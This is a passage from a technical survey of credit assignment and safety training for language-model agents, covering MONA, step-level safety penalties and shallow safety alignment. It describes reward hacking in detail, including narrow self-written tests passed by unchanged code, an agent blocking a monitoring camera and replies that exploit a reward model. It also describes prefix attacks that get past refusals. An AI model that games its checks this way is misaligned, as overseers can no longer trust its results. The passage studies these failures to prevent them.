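*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify its own important turns. When the transcript becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and lists the turns that held key evidence. Only the listed turns can receive extra credit.

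A model could exploit this by citing every turn, so a program checks the citations against the other rollouts for the same prompt. It treats two searches as the same turn if they return mostly the same documents. A cited turn in a successful rollout normally gets a boost. The boost is larger if at least two successful rollouts cite the turn and no failed one does, and it disappears if a failed rollout cites the turn. A cited turn in a failed rollout gets a larger penalty if at least two failed rollouts cite it and no successful one does. All other turns keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

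These adjustments multiply the advantage by a positive number, so they never change its sign. The deletion at turn 3 would keep an advantage of at least +1, and could get more if the agent cited it as the step that solved the problem.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants. The two studies of BrowseComp-Plus used different training data and test procedures, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

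| Benchmark and model | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.8 | 85.5 | – | – |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 | – |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 | – |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 26.1 | – | 40.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 38.2 | – | 47.0 |
| GAIA, Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 | – | 39.2 |

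GiGPO loses its lead over GRPO in most of the research tasks, as one would expect if states seldom repeat there.

Part of Self-Credit's gain comes from the summaries. A baseline that writes summaries but copies one score to every turn reached 36.9% with the 32-billion-parameter model and 32.1% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Self-Credit beat this baseline by about 10 and 8.5 points, respectively. Yin and colleagues averaged three runs, but the test had only 83 questions, so the choice of questions alone could move a score by about 5 points.

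Citations alone were not enough. When training boosted every cited turn in successful rollouts without checking the other rollouts, the smaller model reached 28.9%, less than it did with summaries but no turn-level credit. Without the extra penalty for turns that recur in failures, it fell to 26.5%, searching excessively and not learning to settle on an answer.

A crude score for each turn can also hurt performance. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes a test that used a judge's reward for each turn directly as that turn's advantage, without subtracting an average as a baseline. Qwen3-4B scored 33.0 on multi-turn tool use, compared with 35.6 when the whole sequence shared one advantage. Omitting the baseline makes updates noisier, which may explain the lower score.

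Training can raise an agent's task success without improving each step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the actions a model takes from identical states before and after training. The trained model's individual steps were not consistently better and were sometimes worse. Its advantage appeared mainly late in the trajectory. A team therefore has to test a harmful action directly to find out whether training removed it.

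### Reasoning tokens and action tokens

A turn usually contains a long stretch of reasoning and a short command, and only the command affects the environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that commands made up between 3% and 15% of the tokens in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they made up about 4% of a 3-billion-parameter model's output.

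A frozen model's per-token uncertainty about the command tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between rollouts for the same prompt. Its uncertainty about the reasoning tokens did not correlate with that variation.

The ActFocus method reduces the weight of reasoning tokens in the update and raises the weight of uncertain command tokens. In a turn with 96 reasoning tokens and 4 command tokens, cutting the reasoning weight to 0.1 raises the command's share of the total weight from 4% to 29%. Across four environments and two model sizes in each, ActFocus beat ordinary PPO by an average of 17 points. The largest gain was on small Sudoku puzzles, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 16.2% to 81.4%. ActFocus beat GRPO by an average of 34.6 points, partly because GRPO often reached a good policy and then lost it.

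Reasoning still needed some credit, since training on WebShop eventually collapsed when the weight on reasoning was zero. The best weight was higher on WebShop (0.3) than in Sokoban (0.1), perhaps because a shopping agent has to keep improving how it rewords searches and compares products.

A safety penalty on the command tokens alone has little effect if the agent has already decided in its reasoning to delete the backups, because the deletion command is then almost certain to follow. Penalizing the whole turn also discourages the decision, but brings back the risk that the agent learns to leave the decision out of its written reasoning.

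### Penalising unsafe steps

All the gains so far are in task success. Two projects have tested safety training on individual steps, both with agents that search for information before they answer. Such agents answer harmful requests more often than the same models do without search. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues found that one model's rate of harmful answers on a standard test rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it could search.

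*SafeSearch* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on ordinary questions and harmful requests. A judge model scored the final answer to each harmful request, giving −1.5 if it was unsafe and 1 to 4 for helpfulness if it was safe. A helpful safe answer might explain the law on tracking someone without giving instructions. The judge also rated each search query. A safe query received a small reward at its last token, and an unsafe one received a penalty 3.5 times as large.

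The table shows simple averages over three sets of harmful requests and three sets of ordinary questions. Every row includes the reward for correct answers to ordinary questions.

| Added safety rewards | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Harmful requests that led to a search (%) | Ordinary questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 2.56 | 68.0 | 44.0 |
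| Safe or unsafe answer | 1.2 | 1.61 | 6.2 | 41.3 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, and queries | 2.0 | 1.65 | 21.4 | 43.5 |
| Safety and helpfulness of answer | 6.1 | 2.34 | 33.8 | 43.2 |
| Safety and helpfulness of answer, and queries | 1.4 | 2.50 | 11.7 | 45.2 |

The effect of scoring queries depended on whether the final reward included helpfulness. When it did, scoring queries cut harmful answers from 6.1% to 1.4%, made safe answers more helpful and did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. When the final reward only separated safe answers from unsafe ones, the model without query scores mostly stopped searching and refused without offering anything useful. Adding the scores brought back some searching, and harmful answers rose slightly.

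The query scores had a surprisingly large effect, because the weights that Zhan and colleagues used made the penalty small. A first unsafe query lowered the reward by 0.035, while one extra point of helpfulness raised it by 1. They found similar benefits at other weights above zero. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of the most adversarial requests.

The same judge provided the training signal and measured the original results. Shen, Zhou and colleagues later used GPT-4o-mini to judge an agent trained with this method and found harmful answers to 20.0% of requests, compared with the 1.4% originally reported. The two judges' rates for the untrained agent were much closer, at 52.1% and 46.8%. The trained model may have learned what its own judge accepts, or the later training run may have gone less well.

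In *COMPASS* (2026), Shen and colleagues corrected steps instead of scoring them during reinforcement learning. They searched through many ways an agent could handle a harmful request to find the first step where the risk crossed a threshold. The model then wrote a safer replacement for that step. The original and the replacement formed a DPO pair with the same history, so the comparison applied to that step rather than the whole trajectory. Later risky steps and the harmful final answer supplied further pairs.

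With Qwen2.5-7B, this training reduced harmful answers from 52.1% to 18.0% and raised correct answers to ordinary questions from 28.4% to 35.3%. The improvement on ordinary questions probably came from the 8,000 such questions also included in the training data. Training on final answers alone led to more harmful answers than the full method and longer searches, with an average of about four steps per harmful request instead of about three. Training the agent to imitate the safe replacements, without comparing them with rejected versions, also kept harm low but made the agent worse at ordinary questions.

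Neither project compared penalizing one damaging action with applying the same penalty to the whole trajectory. Their agents searched a fixed collection of documents and could not delete anything.

### Safety training with whole trajectories

Training on whole trajectories can also make agents safer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built tasks for agents that operate a computer, with hazards such as deceptive pop-ups and fake websites. They check after every step whether the agent has triggered a hazard, because it could cause harm and then restore the screen before the task ends. If the agent triggers any hazard, the whole trajectory counts as unsafe and scores zero, however well the task went.

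If GRPO used that score in the deletion example, the rollout with the deletion would count as one more failure. Each of its 20 turns would get −0.77, a milder penalty than the earlier −1.89 but one that still doesn't single out the deletion.

Kang and colleagues taught safety by imitation, training Qwen3.5-9B on successful tasks, trajectories that avoided a hazard and finished the job, and refusals of harmful requests. The model then completed 49.7% of ordinary computer tasks and avoided harm in 66.3% of risky ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion raised the completion rate to 54.2% and lowered the harm-avoidance rate only to 64.3%. Most of the safety gain came from the refusals, while the hazard-avoiding trajectories helped the agent keep completing tasks.

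*RUBAS* (2026) scores complete trajectories on four scales: tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. It reports that this improves safety with little loss of usefulness. Separate scores give more information about what went wrong, but they don't identify the turn where it happened.

Some agents can identify the bad step themselves. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played small grid games with hidden dangers and revised their own written safety rules between rounds. A single warning per game led to the same final results as warnings tied to particular steps, though sometimes one round later. The models learned by reviewing what they had done, without any change to their parameters. GRPO does not include this kind of reasoning about which step caused the warning.

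### False alarms and safe alternatives

Penalizing individual steps requires an accurate detector, and false alarms add up over a long task. Suppose 1% of turns are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns. About 85% of the penalties then fall on harmless turns, and a harmless rollout of 20 turns has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the false alarms follow a pattern, such as flagging every deletion, the agent will learn to avoid useful work.

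*StepGuard* (2026) reports that existing detectors range from blocking too much to blocking too little. Its own detector also blocked too much after ordinary fine-tuning, so a later stage of reinforcement learning gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the detector was currently classifying less accurately.

Rewarding a safe alternative also helps. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for making no tool call when a request is malicious. If the request is ambiguous and involves a sensitive tool, the agent earns its reward by asking the user for confirmation first. In the deletion example, the agent could then ask about the backups at turn 3 and still finish the job.

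### Harm from a combination of harmless steps

An agent can cause harm even when none of its steps is harmful on its own. For example, an agent might export a customer list to a folder at turn 4 and create a public link to that folder at turn 9. Both actions are routine, but together they make the list public. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) argues for this reason that one cannot judge an agent's safety from a single action.

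A judge that is shown only the current command will approve both steps, and more rollouts won't correct the mistake. A judge that is shown the history can flag the link at turn 9. Penalising the link in that context discourages the model from sharing a folder that holds customer data, with less risk of discouraging it from creating links in general. Given enough rollouts, a penalty on the whole trajectory can have the same effect, because rollouts that export the list without publishing it are not penalised.

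Another possibility is to penalize each step for the risk it adds, much as TRACE credits each call for progress. Suppose the estimated chance of a leak is 1% at first, 10% after the export and 100% once the link exists. If the total penalty for a leak is 2, the export gets a penalty of 0.18 and creating the link gets 1.80. This slightly discourages the export, which is reasonable if exports often lead to leaks. The penalties depend on the risk estimates, so if the judge underestimates the danger of the export, nearly all of the penalty will go to creating the link.

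Search agents can split a harmful request into innocent-looking queries, and COMPASS searches for such cases when building its training data. As evidence of the problem, Shen and colleagues point out that 43.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were still harmful after unsafe queries were blocked. But 45.9% of the same model's answers were harmful without search, so blocking unsafe queries may only have returned it to its usual behaviour. Their results do not establish how much of the harm came from combining safe queries.

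Developers can also deal with combined risk while the agent is running. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) proposes compressing the trajectory so far into an internal safety signal and feeding that signal to the model before each new action. The model would then have information about the earlier export when it decides whether to create the link, and developers would not have to assign blame to either step.

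## Choosing how far ahead an agent is optimised

A team that scores every step of an agent's work still has to decide which scores count towards each action. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of writing the tests.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Credit for writing the tests, all rewards counted | Credit, own score only |
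|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Narrow | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

The optimisation horizon is how many of the later rewards training counts towards an action, and changing it can reverse which tests training favours even when the scores stay the same. Training that counts only the score for the tests favours thorough tests by 0.04, in line with the grader's preference, but training that counts both scores favours narrow tests by 0.26.

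Adding up step scores can also cause problems in training when no step sets up another. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model that scored each step of a solution. When each solution step was credited with the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training. The sum had favoured opening steps that planned the solution over the error-prone steps that carried it out, so the model learned to plan without solving the problems.

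They then replaced the sum with a minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the average rose to 49.3. But at about training step 270, the model began to exploit the reward model by writing empty replies or phrases such as "Thank you", which scored highly. Using the minimum does not shorten the horizon, because an early step can still be penalised for a later one, but the result shows that the rule for combining scores can matter as much as the scores themselves.

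### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting the horizon to a single step. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that picks, in each state $s_i$, the action

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r_T\big]\Big).$$

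Here $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for the current action, $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$ are the rewards at the later steps up to the last one, $T$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets the weight of those later rewards. At $\gamma=1$ they all count in full, and at $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right).$$

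The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without approval, an agent would have no reason to open a file or run a search unless doing so earned an immediate reward.

The change to the training code is small. The agent completes whole tasks as usual, and a program then splits each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the ordinary update on them. In the language-model experiments, a step is a complete response of up to 4,096 tokens. A response therefore gets no credit for rewards at later steps, but each token within it still gets credit for the score of the whole response.

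The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, each necessary for the reward but none sufficient alone. For example, an agent that writes narrow tests earns little reward until it also writes a program that exploits them. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and a reward counted in training depends on it. Under ordinary training, an action can affect every later state and reward, and all those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Training no longer gives the agent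 a reason to write tests that will be easy to pass later, but it still gives the agent a reason to make the overseer think well of the current action.

MONA also reduces the penalty needed to discourage a harmful step. In the example of the agent that deleted a colleague's backups, the penalty had to exceed about 1.14 because the deletion shared the credit for the finished job. Under MONA, the deletion gets none of that credit, so the overseer only has to rate it slightly below the alternatives. But if the overseer sees only that the deletion frees disk space and approves of it, training will encourage it.

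### What the approval may depend on

The approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good in advance, not how it turned out. Suppose the overseer waited until the program had run and approved of the tests if the program had passed them. The approval would then pass the later reward back to the test-writing step, and training would again favour narrow tests. At the extreme, an overseer who computes the approval from the final result of the real task is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

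Between these extremes, Farquhar and colleagues describe several options. In the safest, the overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect a looser rule to be the right choice more often: the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent carries on from there. This uses the fact that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. Handing the prediction to a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. Traders might correctly foresee that narrow tests will lead to a high score and bid up the approval without anyone pointing out that the score would be undeserved.

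An experiment with loan applications supports the warning. MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced, but the hack returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task.

How well a MONA agent can perform depends on the approval. If the approval equals the reward an optimal policy would be expected to collect from the next state on, MONA produces an optimal policy. If it equals the reward an expert would be expected to collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Both results assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the reward, so they offer less reassurance when the reward is inaccurate.

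### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem, then wrote a solution with the tests in view. A frozen copy of the same model graded each test for valid input and correct expected output, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The solution's reward was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test reward had a weight of 0.1, so the solution's reward was much larger.

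The data contained 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with separate tests that the agent never saw, which measured its true performance. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it did too well for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the solution back to the agent's own tests.

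Ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but it did worse on the held-out tests and solved fewer of the actual problems.

The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote mostly reasonable code, but on a problem about capitalising letters in each word of a string, the ordinary agent's tests contained only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its solution returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's solution sorted it. Calling the sort function would have added eight characters to the ordinary agent's solution, lowering its reward by 0.016 and gaining nothing on those tests.

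Both agents tried such strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. MONA did not directly reward thorough tests, though, because the grader did not check coverage. The tests were probably broad largely because the model already tended to write broad tests, and nothing in the training discouraged this. If a model wrote narrow tests from the start, a team would need a grader that also checks coverage.

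The researchers designed these tasks to bring out multi-step hacking, so the results don't show how common it is. They also built an auction environment, where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this but never settled on it, and ended up bidding to their limits under both methods.

### Blocking the camera

One experiment varied the optimisation horizon in a small grid world. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. The approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, with random noise added to imitate a less reliable overseer.

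With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, but with a long horizon it cheated by blocking the camera. Noisier approval made short-sighted agents fail more often, so they needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could still perform well without cheating at some horizon. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent cheated.

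In another run, the agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This shows that the method can correct an established multi-step hack as well as steer the agent away from discovering one. However, the approval in this run was perfect, which no human overseer would match.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a less perfect overseer. Heath calculated from the original project's released results that ordinary PPO cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained classifiers to predict whether an action was part of intended or cheating behaviour, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but behaved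 as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. The agent usually failed at the task, so it had few chances to cheat. Longer training might have made it competent, or taught it to block the camera.

### Where to cut a step

What MONA prevents depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent wrote its tests and its program in one response with one score, the trick with narrow tests would fit inside a single step, and training with MONA would reward it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that an overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

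Single-step hacks remain possible at any step size. In the test-writing task, the agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. A penalty on long code discourages this, but MONA does not. MONA also doesn't prevent bluffs and lies within one response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that every extra component of a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, so the approval may itself add opportunities for hacking.

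A horizon of a few steps is a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. It gives no direct weight to rewards beyond the cut-off, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. Rewards beyond the cut-off can still influence the agent indirectly, because they shape how it will act at the next step, and training for the current step takes that behaviour into account. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps ends badly.

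Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. A short-sighted agent may carry out the first half of a hack because it looks useful in itself, and then only need to learn the second half. A model may also pursue goals it learned elsewhere in training over many steps, regardless of what MONA rewards.

### What a shorter horizon costs

MONA can miss good strategies for the same reason it misses bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that looked good would have discouraged it. In Go, this would only make the program weaker, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is unreliable, a surprising plan that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

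Experiments with discounting give some idea of how much the choice of horizon can reduce task performance. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks across several apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off others. After each turn, a program reran the checks that define success and rewarded any progress. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

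| Model | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.1 | 78.7 |

With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a success 10 turns away counts for 60% of its value, and one 30 turns away counts for 21%. Among successful attempts at the same task, early turns therefore get the most credit in the shortest attempt. The two smaller models learned to use 9% and 20% fewer turns than models trained with GRPO, and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks that needed those turns.

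Sometimes an agent should learn to finish quickly. *GEM* (2025) describes an agent that had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Smaller discount factors moved it towards the best strategy, which halves the remaining range with each guess and takes about 5.6 turns.

Neither experiment tested MONA, which would replace the lost foresight with approval. ProCredit does the opposite of MONA, taking its step rewards from real outcomes and summing them to the end of the task. This design is sensible when the checks capture what the user wants, but it would also reward an agent for passing them by tampering with something earlier.

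### Whether current agents need it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of their time because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. They advised improving monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss them. Their employer, Google DeepMind (2025), presented MONA as part of its research on keeping AI systems' long-term plans understandable.

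Two benchmarks from May 2026 suggest that longer tasks leave more room for reward hacking. In *SpecBench* (2026), hacking by coding agents became more severe as the programs they had to build grew. More capable models hacked less but did not stop. The paper attributes the increase to connections between a program's parts multiplying much faster than the tests of individual features.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents chains of up to seven connected tasks. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The rise was steeper in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero in all four task families.

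These results don't show that MONA would help, because an agent can cheat at one step of a long task without having prepared for it earlier. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself, which explains the jump at five tasks more simply than the length of the chain does.

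## Why safety training mostly changes the first tokens

Safety training may change little beyond the opening of a response, even when every token receives the score for the whole response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with their base models, the versions before chat and safety training. On harmful answers, each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's mainly at the first few tokens. The paper calls this problem shallow safety alignment.

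In one of their experiments, which used 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started the base models' replies with similar openings and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
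| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a response that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making refusal openings likely. In the extreme case, it lowers the probability of the first harmful token to zero and leaves the rest of the harmful answer certain to follow if that token is present. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest.

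### Measuring the change at each position

To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the same instructions. The aligned model and its base model both read an instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of its harmful answer. The KL divergence between their predictions for the next token is

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

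where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Averaging $D_k$ over many answers gives one value for each position.

Suppose the aligned model gives "I" a 99% probability and "Sure" 1% at the first position, while the base model gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence between the models is 1.14. If at position 40 the aligned model splits 52% to 48% between two words and the base model splits 50% to 50%, the divergence is only 0.0008. In both model families, the measured divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

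However, the later values are not zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from about 1.8 to about 0.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. The measure includes every change between the base and chat models, such as a preference for bullet points, and doesn't show whether a change makes the model safer.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of text that occur in training. People who write demonstrations hardly ever start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so training has almost no opportunity to penalise what would follow one. Three later explanations are based on the training signal itself.

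### When later tokens cannot change the score

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers a model that training adjusts to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]+D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\text{Harm}(y)$ scores a complete response between 0 and 1, $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{base}}$ is the base model, and $\lambda$ is the weight on avoiding harm.

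The proof follows a running forecast. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the first $t$ tokens are in place and the model itself writes the rest. Each token changes the forecast by $\Delta_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$, and these changes add up to the final score:

$$\text{Harm}(y)=h_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t.$$

The policy gradient multiplies this total by the push for each token. For the push at position $t$, the forecast changes before $t$ drop out, just as earlier rewards do. The changes after $t$ also drop out, because the forecast is right on average, so they average to zero whichever token the model picks at $t$. This leaves only $\Delta_t$ and gives Han and Hu's covariance formula with harm in place of the reward. Position $t$ contributes the average covariance between $h_t$ and the push for its token.

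Take a model that answers a harmful request in two tokens. The first is "No" or "Sure", and $p$ is the probability of "Sure". After "Sure", the second token either continues the harmful answer or turns back, and $q$ is the probability of turning back. Suppose the grader marks every answer that starts with "Sure" as harmful. Expected harm is then $p$ and doesn't depend on $q$. In the formula, $h_2$ is 1 for both second tokens, so the covariance is zero. Training therefore lowers $p$ but does not push $q$ either way.

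Young defines the harm horizon as the last position that can still affect the harm score. More exactly, it is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score of practically every response the model could write. In the example, $k=1$. According to the theorem, positions beyond the horizon contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

Real responses seldom have such a sharp cut-off, so Young also defines the harm information $I_t$, the average variance of $h_t$ given the earlier tokens. The gradient from position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. If each position had its own parameters and $\lambda$ were small, the KL divergence at that position would be at most proportional to $\lambda^2I_t$, so positions with little influence on harm would stay close to the base model.

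The theorem assumes a fixed prompt, a fixed harm score that depends only on the finished text, and an average over responses that the model itself writes. A learned reward model may have its own horizon, or give misleading scores to unusual text. The result concerns where training applies pressure, so a base model that already tends to turn back from a harmful response would still do so after training.

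The result changes if the grader marks an answer as safe when the model says "Sure" and then turns back. Expected harm becomes $p(1-q)$. With $p=0.5$, raising $q$ by 0.1 lowers expected harm by 0.05. Once training has brought $p$ down to 0.001, the same increase lowers it by only 0.0001. The second token now has a training signal, but the signal fades as the model learns to refuse, which is the explanation Qi and colleagues give. A team has to change the score if it ignores later tokens, but if the problem is that the model rarely reaches a harmful opening, the team can keep the score and start training from such openings.

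### When the model already knows how to continue

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines autoregressive consistency as a base model's tendency to continue what it has begun. In the idealised version, the model gives every token after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, whether the text is a refusal or a harmful answer.

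A model learns little from tokens it already predicts confidently, because training pushes up a token's raw score by one minus the token's probability. In the refusal "I cannot help with that", if the model gives "I" a probability of 20% and "that" a probability of 95%, the pushes are 0.8 and 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and show that predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's over a limited number of training steps.

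Lyu and colleagues measured a weaker effect than they had assumed. They had Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B predict the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing, and describe the result as support for a soft version of their assumption.

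The soft version changes the mathematics considerably. At a probability of 0.5, the push is still 0.5, and the bound is larger than any push a token can produce, so it rules nothing out. The bound also grows with the number of later tokens, so many small pushes could add up. The proof for a whole training run requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows. This limits how far the parameters can move, so the proof doesn't describe what longer training would do.

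Even large training updates on the later tokens of a refusal would mainly teach the model how to continue a refusal, because the preceding text would contain nothing harmful. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on complete refusals, and prefix attacks of 25 tokens or more still succeeded over 75% of the time.

### Whether gradients weaken with position

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to token position. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less context and influence every later prediction. Later tokens contribute only to their own part of the loss, so training leaves them partly learned, which the researchers call incomplete learning.

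The argument is hard to reconcile with how transformers work. A prediction at position 300 passes through the same layers, with the same parameters, as one at position 3, and it can attend directly to any earlier token. Early positions have no separate parameters that could receive more of the gradient. Gradients can still be larger at early tokens. Qi and colleagues measured this when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, but the model had also predicted those tokens worst. The result fits an explanation based on surprise at least as well as one based on position.

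Bach and colleagues use the number of base-favoured tokens as a sign of incomplete learning. These are tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 of them at the earliest positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are difficult to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so if the two models' probabilities differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. When safety training makes "Sure" less likely, "Sure" becomes one of those tokens. A high count may therefore mark a place where training has changed the model's predictions a great deal.

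### What would separate the explanations

The table sets out how the three explanations differ.

| Explanation | Why later tokens change little | Where the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Young | They no longer affect the harm score | Where the response becomes safe or harmful |
| Lyu and colleagues | The model already predicts them | Where the model is least sure of the demonstrated text |
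| Bach and colleagues | Their gradients are weaker | At the start |

In ordinary chat training, all three point to the opening of the response. The first two are also closely related. If a model is certain to continue whatever it has begun, its first few tokens determine how harmful the response will be. Strong autoregressive consistency therefore creates a harm horizon, a point after which later tokens no longer affect how harmful the response is.

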